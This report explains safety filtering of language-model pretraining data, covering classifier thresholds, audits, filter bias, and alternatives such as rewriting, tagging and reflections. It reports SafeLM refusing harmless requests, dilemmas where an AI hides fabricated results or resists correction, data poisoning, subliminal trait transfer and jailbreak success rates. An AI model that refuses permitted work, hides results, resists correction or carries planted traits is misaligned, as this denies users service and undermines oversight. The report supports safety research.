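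Filtering took a larger share of machine time than the operation count suggests. The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18 percent of the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours used to train one model. By operation count, the figure was 0.83 percent, but that count omits work on ordinary processors, during which the GPUs may have been idle. However, a developer can filter a corpus once and train many models on it, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

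The main weakness of a two-stage filter is that the classifier never receives the documents the blocklist does not flag. If the blocklist catches 98 percent of harmful documents and the classifier confirms 90 percent of those, overall recall is about 88 percent, and improving the classifier cannot raise it above 98 percent.

### Anthropic's comparison of scorers

Chen and colleagues compared several methods by their F1 scores. F1 combines precision, *P*, and recall, *R*, in one number between 0 and 1:

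F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The hypothetical classifier from the first section, with a precision of 75 percent and a recall of 60 percent, has an F1 of 0.67. Lowering its threshold raises recall to 90 percent but reduces precision to 45 percent, and F1 drops to 0.60. A filter that flags everything in a corpus where 1 percent is harmful has perfect recall but an F1 of 0.02.

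Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written description of harmful content in its prompt, was the best scorer, at 0.96. A much smaller model, which Chen and colleagues had trained further on labelled examples, reached 0.94. They used the small model to score the whole corpus because Claude was too expensive to run on all of it.

They measured these F1 scores on synthetic documents because they had no labelled real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it trained to be helpful without refusing wrote the harmful ones by answering questions about weapons. These answers are probably easier to classify than web pages, which mix topics and often mention weapons in passing. The test may also have favored Claude, since the same family of models wrote the documents.

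The ranking did not hold on real pretraining data. Chen and colleagues trained models on data from three filters and tested how much the models knew about weapons and ordinary science. The small model alone did about as well as the small model combined with a list of dangerous names. Adding the prompted Claude model as a second step gave worse results, and models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

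Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, or that a short description cannot capture what counts as harmful as well as labelled examples can. The second step may also have cleared documents that the small model had rightly flagged. The comparison shows that a high F1 on synthetic documents is weak evidence that a scorer will work on a real corpus. It does not establish that prompted models make poor filters in general, because the effects of filtering in this study were only a few percentage points.

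### Setting the threshold

The published counts for the embedding classifier in SafeLM's scorer show the effect of each possible threshold. The test set has 3,001 pages. GPT-4o-mini gave 151 of them a score of 3 or more, and these are the pages counted as harmful in the table.

| Flag pages scoring at least | Pages flagged | Harmful pages among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
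| 1 | 542 | 138 | 25% | 91% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 368 | 128 | 35% | 85% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 199 | 103 | 52% | 68% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 107 | 69 | 64% | 46% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 72 | 50 | 69% | 33% | 0.45 |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 3, but a lower threshold may be better. Lowering it from 3 to 1 catches 35 more harmful pages and removes 308 more harmless ones, or about nine harmless pages for each harmful one. This is worthwhile if missing a harmful page is more than about nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, which is surely true for weapon designs but may well not be for insults.

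The same reasoning gives a removal threshold for classifiers that output probabilities. Suppose a document is harmful with probability *p*, keeping a harmful document causes a loss of *M*, and removing a harmless one causes a loss of *R*. The expected loss is *pM* from keeping the document and (1 − *p*)*R* from removing it. Removal has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *R* / (*R* + *M*).

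O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold at 0.0105, so their classifier rejects any document with an estimated chance of about 1 percent or more of containing proxy knowledge. They chose a value that removed about 5 percent of the midtraining documents, preferring to remove too much rather than too little. At a threshold of 0.5, the same pipeline removed 2 percent. By the formula, a threshold of 0.0105 treats a missed document as about 94 times as bad as a wrongly removed one, but they did not derive it from the formula, and the classifier's outputs may not be accurate probabilities.

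Setting a threshold by the share of documents it removes, as *Apertus* also did for toxicity, makes the loss of data predictable. But a corpus with very little harmful text then loses the same share as one with a lot.

Chen and colleagues instead tested thresholds by their effect on trained models. They plotted the models' knowledge of weapons against their useful abilities at various thresholds and chose 0.939, which reduced that knowledge without significantly reducing the abilities. This method measures what the developer cares about, but it requires training models, and the best threshold for a small model may not suit a larger one. The classifiers behind the 0.939 and 0.0105 thresholds learned from different examples, so their outputs are on different scales and the higher threshold is not necessarily more lenient.

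People also disagree about the harm of keeping or removing a text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences. They were asked whether they would remove each sentence and what harm could follow from keeping or removing it, rather than whether it was toxic. The students agreed on whether to remove a sentence in 85 percent of cases, but two people picking sentences at random, at about the same rates as these students, would have agreed about 72 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. The study deliberately included many sentences on which automatic filters disagreed, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

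### Labels for separate harms

With a single score, a developer has to use one threshold for harms that differ greatly in severity. Some recent classifiers use a taxonomy, a structured list of kinds of harm, so that developers can treat each kind separately. *Opir* (2026) has 16 broad categories, divided into 126 narrower ones and 854 specific labels. Its category for weapons of mass destruction contains 67 of the specific labels. With these labels, a developer could remove a page that has even a small chance of describing a nerve agent, but remove a page for insults only when the classifier is nearly certain.

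The taxonomy also has labels for safe text on dangerous subjects, including harm prevention, defensive cybersecurity and general medical information. The pool page could get one of these labels instead of a moderately high score for toxic chemicals. But finer labels are harder to learn and to check, because there are few examples of rare harms and each category needs its own test of precision and recall.

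Developers may not have such detailed filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, leaves detection for individual harms to future training runs.

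## How often are safety scores wrong, and what do they miss?

Because most documents are harmless, a safety classifier with a low error rate can still flag far more harmless documents than harmful ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. For example, a hypothetical pool contains 500 million documents, and 0.1 percent of them are harmful. The classifier flags 90 percent of the harmful documents (its recall) and 2 percent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

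| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,440,000 |
| Not flagged | 50,000 | 489,510,000 | 489,560,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 499,500,000 | 500,000,000 |

Only about 4 percent of the flagged documents are harmful. The classifier is wrong about just one harmless document in 50, but the pool has 999 harmless documents for every harmful one. If *h* is the share of documents that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

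precision = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Precision therefore depends on the share of harmful documents in the pool as well as on the classifier. If 5 percent of the pool were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 70 percent. About 5 percent of the pages in the test set for SafeLM's scorer counted as harmful, so its precision there is a poor guide to its precision on a pool with a much smaller share of harmful pages. For half of the flagged documents in the invented pool to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.09 percent.

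A second classifier could recheck the flagged documents. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent errors, about 605,000 documents would remain flagged, 67 percent of them harmful, and recall would fall to 81 percent. But two classifiers that both react to phrases like "toxic gas" would wrongly flag many of the same documents, so precision would improve less.

A filter with low precision does little damage if the safe documents it removes resemble the rest of the pool, but it does more if its mistakes fall mostly on one subject or one group of people, because few similar documents may be left.

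### The audit of the SafeLM scorer

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* scored its corpus with an embedding classifier from the SafeLM project, which gave 1.0 percent of the unique documents a 5, the most severe score. When Claude Opus 4.6, a large Anthropic model, rechecked 975 of those documents, it confirmed only 2.7 percent as severe and rated 61 percent benign (a score of 0 or 1).

Besides safety data sheets, the typical false alarms were WHOIS records (which show who registered a web address), source code, piracy keywords and spam written for search engines. The classifier probably flagged WHOIS records because they can contain a name, a street address and a phone number, and SafeLM's rubric gives a 5 to private details disclosed without consent. It probably flagged safety data sheets because they are full of words about poison and burns. Several of the other types contain little ordinary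 prose, so the classifier may have had few similar examples in training.

The developers also rechecked 1,000 documents with a score of 3 or 4. Claude gave a lower score to 85 percent of the 3s and 98 percent of the 4s, and raised three of the 1,000 documents to a 5. At a threshold of 3, any document lowered from a 3 no longer counts as harmful, while a 4 still counts if it drops only to a 3. Documents with a score of 3 make up 2.7 percent of the corpus, and all flagged documents make up 4.7 percent. If the audited samples are representative, at least 62 percent of the flagged documents were false alarms by Claude's labels: (0.85 × 2.7 + 0.61 × 1.0) / 4.7.

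That is worse than the 48 percent in the SafeLM developers' own test of an embedding classifier. The pool may explain part of the difference. The Dolma 3 mix had already gone through an address blocklist and a quality filter, so it probably contained less harmful text than ordinary web pages. The labels also came from different models, and Claude may apply the rubric more leniently than GPT-4o-mini. The audit measures agreement with Claude, which can be wrong too.

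The audit does not measure how many harmful documents the classifier missed, because it included only documents with a score of 3 or more. To count misses, the developers would have to label a very large sample of documents with lower scores. In the invented pool, about one unflagged document in 9,800 is harmful. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged documents would have about a 10 percent chance of containing any harmful ones, and finding 30 would take about 294,000 documents. If a model did the labelling and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless documents, it would add about 294 false alarms to those 30.

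Developers can instead search for harmful examples where a classifier is likely to miss them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company did this when filtering violent and sexual images from the image generator's training data. OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of its classifier on different parts of its labelled images to find harmful ones that the classifier tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled images for similar ones and had people label them. This improves recall on kinds of harm the developer already has examples of, but it does not estimate how many harmful images of other kinds remain.

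False alarms were a small problem for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* because its main method adds a comment to a flagged document and leaves the text in place. If a developer with the same error rate deleted flagged documents instead, most of the deleted text would be harmless.

### What filters remove by mistake

The blocklist for C4, a large web corpus, is the best-documented case of lopsided mistakes. C4's developers dropped every page that contained any word on a list compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) grouped 100,000 of the dropped pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. The remaining 69 percent of pages were not necessarily all mistakes, since some may have been hateful, which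 the list also targeted.

The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mention a sexual orientation than pages that mention a race or ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample, 22 percent of the removed pages with the word "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The blocklist also removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English.

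The dialect figures are rough because they come from a model trained on tweets. African American English makes up 0.07 percent of the finished C4 corpus, and working backward from the removal rates gives about 0.11 percent before filtering. These figures imply that C4 would have had very little African American English even without the blocklist, and that the blocklist made this large gap worse. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommends against blocklist filtering for web corpora, partly because whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and where.

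Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested whether newer filters have similar effects. They drew five samples of English pages from the August 2024 Common Crawl and identified the people named in them who had an entry in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample had about 103,000 pages and 128,000 mentions of people. They sorted the mentions by gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and for some minorities in Western countries. The table shows the share of mentions that five harm filters removed.

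| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |

A group of women has the highest removal rate in every row, and in four out of five rows it is Western women. For Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, the gap is only a few mentions per sample. For the fastText classifier and Profanity-check, the rate for Western women is three to four times that for Western men.

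These counts include some correct removals. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor, though it is not among the most common occupations of Western women in the samples. The effect on the whole corpus is also small. Even with the C4 word list, the strictest of the five, women's share of all mentions falls only from 21.5 to 21.2 percent. The imbalance on the web before filtering is far larger than this change. But the test covers only people notable enough to be in Wikidata, so it can't measure what happens to text by or about ordinary women.

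The five filters also flag different text as harmful. The fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences. Profanity-check flagged 2,155, including only 36 percent of those flagged by fastText. The most frequent matches for the C4 list were sexual words, while those for HateBase included "slave" and "married to". Switching from one filter to another therefore changes which harms remain in the corpus, even if both remove the same amount of text.

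Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested two quality filters, and their results support the earlier point that such filters can raise the share of harmful text. A filter trained to favor pages like those in Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences but 90.5 percent of those that the harm filters had flagged. A filter modeled on web pages popular with Reddit users kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69.3 percent of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences therefore became about 6 percent more common after the first filter and 26 percent more common after the second. Many of them may have been false alarms, so the increase in harmful text could be smaller or larger.

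Outsiders can rarely run such tests on a commercial corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight kinds of harm filtering, from word lists to human review. They list ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no harm filtering. O'Brien and colleagues write that providers who report safety filtering do not describe their methods or say how much data they removed.

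### Correcting the balance after filtering

OpenAI could measure the side effects of its image filters because it had the data from before and after filtering. The filters removed about 5 percent of hundreds of millions of captioned images, and most of the removed images did not violate its content policy. OpenAI favored recall because making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it more later.

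OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. Filtering also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent, compared with 6 percent for "man".

To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained a small classifier on equal numbers of images from the original and filtered datasets to estimate the probability, *p*, that an image came from the original one. Each image in the filtered dataset then got this weight:

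weight = *p* / (1 − *p*)

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 75 percent of the dogs and 50 percent of the cats, so dogs fall from a half to a third of the images. A classifier that can only tell cats from dogs would give each dog a *p* of 0.6, for a weight of 1.5, and each cat a *p* of about 0.43, for a weight of 0.75. Each remaining dog then counts twice as much as each remaining cat, which restores the original balance.

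The classifier has to be fairly weak for the reweighting to work. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would give all the surviving images the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that recognizes only broad categories. After reweighting, the frequencies of both "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original values.

If a filter removes every page about same-sex marriage, reweighting cannot restore the topic, because it only gives more weight to pages that remain. It also gives extra weight to any harmful item that the filter missed in a reweighted category. OpenAI also loosened the filters for its next image generator, DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training data and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women.

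A better scorer could prevent many of the mistakes described so far, such as scoring a WHOIS record as harmful or a page about same-sex marriage as pornography. *Towards Safer Pretraining* sorts harmful web pages into "topical" and "toxic" by intent. A scorer that does this well could keep the invented pool page while removing instructions for hurting someone.

Even a perfect scorer could change the balance of a dataset. The system card gives two possible reasons why so many of the removed sexual images showed women. The classifier may have learned a bias, or public image collections may contain more sexualized images of women than of men. Better training data for the classifier could fix the bias. If public collections are the cause, a filter that made no mistakes would still remove more images of women, and the developer would need to reweight the remaining images or find more.

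### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence concerns English. Stranisci and Hardmeier used only English pages, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* cautions that many of its analyses may not apply to other languages. It also notes that language-identification programs work disproportionately well for English. A page in a smaller language may therefore go to the wrong filter.

Word lists transfer especially badly between languages. One of the five most frequent matches for the C4 list is "dick", which is also the German word for "thick". A classifier can use the surrounding words, but it needs labelled examples in each language, which may be scarce.

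An overall error rate can hide these problems. Suppose 90 percent of the harmful documents in a corpus are in English, where recall is 90 percent, and the rest are in languages where it is 40 percent. Overall recall is 85 percent, close to the English figure, even though the filter misses 60 percent of the harmful documents in the other languages.

False alarms also do more harm in a smaller language. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, a filter would remove about 670,000 harmless documents from a collection the size of *Manacá-1B*'s. With separate error rates for each language, developers could see where to improve their filters.

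### Facts scattered across documents

The errors described so far all involve documents that a careful reader could judge correctly. Some risks come from combinations of documents, so judging each document separately would miss them, even if every judgment were correct.

Suppose one page lists the ingredients of a household cleaner, and a chemistry lesson on another page explains which gas one of those ingredients gives off when mixed with an acid. Both pages should score 0. A model trained on both might still work out that mixing the cleaner with vinegar is dangerous. That conclusion is useful, but a model could in principle work out a missing step in a weapon recipe the same way.

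A safety score depends only on the document it describes, so no threshold can separate a harmless page from one that is dangerous in combination with another. Scoring every combination is impractical because a pool of 500 million documents has about 125 quadrillion possible pairs, and the relevant facts might be spread over three or more pages.

A developer can respond by removing an entire subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology close to weapon recipes. That removes many of the pieces but also a good deal of useful knowledge, and someone has to decide in advance which subjects to remove. This argument shows a limit of scoring documents one at a time, but it doesn't establish how often a model would connect the facts.

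### Traits in innocuous-looking text

Training data can also pass on a trait without stating anything related to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

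A list of numbers contains nothing that a safety classifier would flag. Cloud and colleagues propose that the student picks up the teacher's preference for cats because both models start from the same weights. The change that makes the teacher prefer cats also slightly changes which numbers it produces. Training the student to match those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, so the student comes to prefer cats too.

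The effect occurs in paraphrased text as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) tested paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original text. Training on a biased teacher's paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. Animal preferences are harmless in themselves, but Cloud and colleagues also reported that misaligned behavior can pass between models in this way.

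Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13 percent when there was no system prompt. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are trained, but that more data strengthens it.

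Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report the effect in a small model even when all its weights are trained. They also tested whether the teacher and student must be the same model. For each run, they checked whether the student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student trained on an unbiased model's numbers. It did in 97 percent of runs when both were the same Pythia model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and training data order, it did in 19 percent of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A few of those runs had much larger increases, up to 61 points.

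Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, while preserving how often each number occurred across the dataset. This removed any pattern within a single list, yet the Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect. OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36 percent. At least in Pythia, then, much of the signal lies in these overall frequencies, which no individual list contains.

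The risk for pretraining is uncertain. Pretraining updates all the weights, and Nief and colleagues found no effect under that condition. But pretraining also uses far more data, and Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthens the effect. The experiments by Nief, Tang and their colleagues all start from an already pretrained model. A web corpus also mixes text from many people and models, which could dilute any one model's influence.

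Training data attribution might detect some of this data. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behavior, whatever the example's content. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three attribution methods on three models. In one model, training on only the 10 percent of tokens that the best method ranked highest produced the same preference for dogs as training on the full dataset. The method worked less well for a preference for elephants in the same model. Ranking whole lists of numbers, which is closer to how developers filter documents, worked poorly in the other two models, apart from some success with dogs.

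Attribution also comes too late to serve as an ordinary filter, because a developer would need to train the model first. The developer would also need to know which trait to look for. Weckbecker and colleagues computed their scores from a student that had already acquired the preference, using questions about the preferred animal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports a related signal in the training updates that such data causes, which may help with auditing.

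Records of origin may be more useful here than a better safety score. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where synthetic data comes from and testing the model that wrote it. A manifest could help by naming the model that generated each document. But testing that model's behavior does not fully predict the risk. Tang and colleagues found that two teacher models with similar preferences can pass them on to very different degrees, depending on where the preference appeared in the teachers' own training documents. Developers also often can't know which model wrote a text collected from the web, or whether a model wrote it at all. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* had already found machine-generated text in C4 in 2021.

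### Planted documents

Someone trying to influence a model can also publish documents for its developers to collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a small, roughly fixed number of planted documents can affect models of very different sizes. A better scorer could catch planted documents that are harmful on their own, but it has no basis for flagging ones that look harmless.

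## What is done with a flagged document, and how does the model's behaviour change?

A developer can delete a flagged document, exclude it from the loss, rewrite it, tag it or add a comment to it. The table shows each option applied to the invented pool page.

| Treatment | What the developer does with the pool page | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes it from the corpus | Nothing |
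| Loss masking | Leaves it in, but ignores the model's errors in predicting it | Nothing, or only how to continue from it |
| Rewriting | Has a language model turn it into, say, a chemistry lesson about the gas | Its facts, in a new setting |
| Tagging | Scatters a special marker through it | The page, and a link between such text and the marker |
| Reflection | Inserts a comment, such as "Pool owners need this warning, because the gas can injure their neighbors too" | The page, and an opinion about it |

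These treatments can affect what a model knows as well as how it behaves. To measure behaviour, researchers mostly use the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. They also count refusals of harmless requests.

### How the alternatives to removal work

Pretraining software normally averages the penalty −ln *p*ₜ over all tokens, where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to token *t*. Loss masking gives each token a value *m*ₜ of 1 or 0, and only tokens with a 1 count:

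loss = Σ *m*ₜ(−ln *p*ₜ) / Σ *m*ₜ

Masking the whole pool page has the same effect as deleting it if no other document shares its training window. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used masking for its filtered model so that the model went through the same batches as the unfiltered one.

When a developer masks only part of a document, the masked part still serves as context. If the developer adds a comment to the pool page and masks everything else, the model learns to produce the comment when the page precedes it, but does not learn to produce the page. Some researchers filter individual tokens, mainly to limit dangerous knowledge.

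Rewriting a flagged document keeps some of its information, but can also lose facts and add details that were not in the original. *Safety Pretraining* used Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to produce more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text, in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. The instructions required each sentence to be safe when read alone. In one published example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The published part of the conversation omits the place and the year, and describes the victims hanging from trees, which the original page does not mention.

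For documents that scored 4 or 5, the developers generated dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. They then had the Llama model turn these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

Tagging inserts a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in a flagged document. The markers amount to 5 percent of the document's length, or about 20 in a 400-token page. The model still trains on the harmful text, but it also learns to assign the marker a higher probability near such text. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this probability when the model generates text. Like ordinary beam search, it extends several partial answers at once, one token at a time. At each step, it computes how likely the marker would be to come next after each candidate, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most likely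 of the remaining candidates. If four candidates have marker probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.01, SafeBeam discards the first two, however fluent they are. Because it always discards half, regardless of how high or low the probabilities are, the candidates it keeps may still be harmful.

A language model wrote the comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* as first-person reflections, using a "constitution" of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty and harm. Each reflection averages 53 tokens and appears at a random point in its document, after a special marker. It responds only to the text before it, and the software prevents the model from using it as context for the rest of the document. The developers added reflections to every document with a score of 3 or more and to an equal amount of harmless text, so that the reflections would not appear only beside harmful material.

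Reflections made up only about 0.55 percent of the training tokens, but generating them took about 13,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly twice the 6,300 needed to train the larger of the project's two model sizes once. A developer can reuse the same reflections for many models, which spreads the compute across them.

### The SafeLM experiment

SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-weight model from *Safety Pretraining*, combines filtering, rewriting, refusal dialogues, moral lessons and tags. Its developers compared it with a model given standard pretraining on raw web data. They tested both models straight after pretraining, after tuning on conversations that included safety examples, and after further training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The table shows the attack success rates.

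| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After conversation and safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further training on maths | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

After safety tuning, the models look almost equally safe. But after further training on harmless maths problems, the standard model gave harmful answers to more than a third of the harmful requests. Earlier work had found the same weakness in other models. The paper's headline result, a fall in attack success from 38.8 to 8.4 percent (8.3 in its chart), was measured after this maths training.

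Only about half of that fall comes from the changes to the training data. The rest requires SafeBeam, which anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch off. For an open model, the more relevant figure is therefore the 23.0 percent measured without SafeBeam. That rate was 0.7 percent before maths training, although the developers describe the increase after that training as marginal for their safety-pretrained models.

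The developers also trained models on successive versions of the data and measured each one after the maths training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 23.0% |

Filtering alone made the result five points worse. The developers say this is because a model that never sees unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. But this filter was much stricter than a threshold of 3. It removed every document with even mild profanity, and about 15 percent of the web pages in their test sample scored above 0. The developers also published no range across repeated training runs, so some of the five-point difference could be chance.

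Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points and refusal dialogues by another 8.5. The paper says that moral lessons brought the largest gain, but in its own chart they brought the smallest, at 2.1 points. (The text gives a final rate of 20.0 percent instead of 23.0, which would still make it the smallest.)

Tags had to be in the pretraining data to work well. When the developers added them only during conversation tuning, about 30 percent of attacks succeeded after the maths training, compared with about 8 percent when the tags were present from the start.

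The evidence on needless refusals is mixed. The paper's introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness", but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found no increase in refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* later tested the released SafeLM on two other sets of harmless requests and found that it refused 33.2 percent of them, compared with 13.6 to 17.2 percent for the project's own models of the same size. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives examples, including SafeLM's refusal to write a diaper advertisement and its objection that a Shakespearean style was inappropriate for a trip to Japan.

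Much of this caution seems to come from SafeLM's conversation tuning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* took the version of SafeLM from before that tuning and tuned it on different conversations. Needless refusals fell to 17.3 percent, but attack success rose. The paper did not apply SafeLM's original tuning to a standard model, which would have shown how much the pretraining contributed.

### When to begin

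SafeLM's developers applied their measures from the first token. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later start works better. They trained models of SafeLM's size on 600 billion tokens. Three models received the rewritten documents and refusals after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training, with only safe text before that point. A fourth trained on only safe text throughout. They ran the experiment with and without tags.

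With ordinary decoding, starting after 20 or 60 percent gave the safest models, both straight after pretraining and after conversation tuning. Training on safe text throughout gave the least safe model straight after pretraining. After further training on maths, starting at 20 percent worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked better, probably because the model had more time to learn what the marker means. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more accurately using those models' internal activations.

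With SafeBeam, the result was different under a stronger attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. Starting after 20 or 60 percent was much safer than starting at the beginning. With ordinary decoding, the timing made no noticeable difference against this attack. The best time to start therefore depends on how people will use the model and which attacks the developer expects.

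A late start also reduces the amount of safety data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, which suggests that timing matters too. To separate the two, they would have to give every model the same amount of safety data and vary only the point in training when they introduce it.

The safety data did not reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2 percent with the earliest start and 36.1 percent with safe text throughout. The difference was larger on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the scores were 12.7 and 6.0 percent. The rewritten documents may have supplied facts that were missing from the safe-only model's training data.

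### Filtering compared with reflections

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* offers a closer comparison of filtering and training with reflections, using five models with 3 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on the unchanged corpus, and another trained with all documents scoring 3 or more masked. The other three trained with reflections, one throughout pretraining, one only in midtraining, and one in both. All five were then tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers that a language model had written to follow the constitution.

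The first test has 678 multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that follows the constitution. The model with reflections throughout pretraining chose that answer 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.2 percent for the unchanged model. On the hardest questions, the gain was about 18 points. Adding reflections only in midtraining made little difference. The test somewhat favors reflections because the developers wrote both the reflections and the questions from the same constitution.

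The second test uses moral dilemmas that the training did not target. In one, an AI system finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. Adding reflections throughout pretraining reduced the share of risky choices by 18.2 percentage points compared with the unchanged corpus. Neither filtering nor adding reflections only during midtraining brought such an improvement. However, the model trained on the unchanged corpus did best on dilemmas about resisting human correction.

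On the third measure, which covered eight tests, all three models with reflections had lower attack success than both the unchanged and the filtered model. Adding reflections only in midtraining worked at least as well as adding them throughout pretraining. All five models refused needlessly at similar rates, so the lower attack success does not come from refusing more often in general.

These gains depend heavily on the later tuning. Before that tuning, the model with reflections throughout made risky choices 2.8 points less often than the unchanged model, and most of the 18.2-point gap appeared afterward. The advantage on the dilemmas did not appear when the developers used the original answers from public conversation datasets instead of the matching ones. Attacks on the model with reflections in both stages succeeded 39 percent of the time with the original answers and 12 percent with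 the matching ones.

Further training on harmless data can also undo the protection against attacks. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models' attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and including reflections from the start gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 percent. This is a much smaller change than rebuilding the pretraining corpus, but it works only if whoever trains the model further includes those examples. The advantage on the constitution and the dilemmas shrank after the chemistry training but did not disappear.

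It is also uncertain how the effect depends on model size. In models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, reflections throughout reduced risky choices by only 2.2 points. The developers see the larger gain at 3 billion weights as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the confidence intervals do not account for differences between repeated training runs.

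The filtering result also depends on the safety classifier. The developers' own audit found that most of the documents it flagged were harmless, so their filtered model mainly shows the effect of removing harmless text. Filtering might have worked better with a more accurate classifier.

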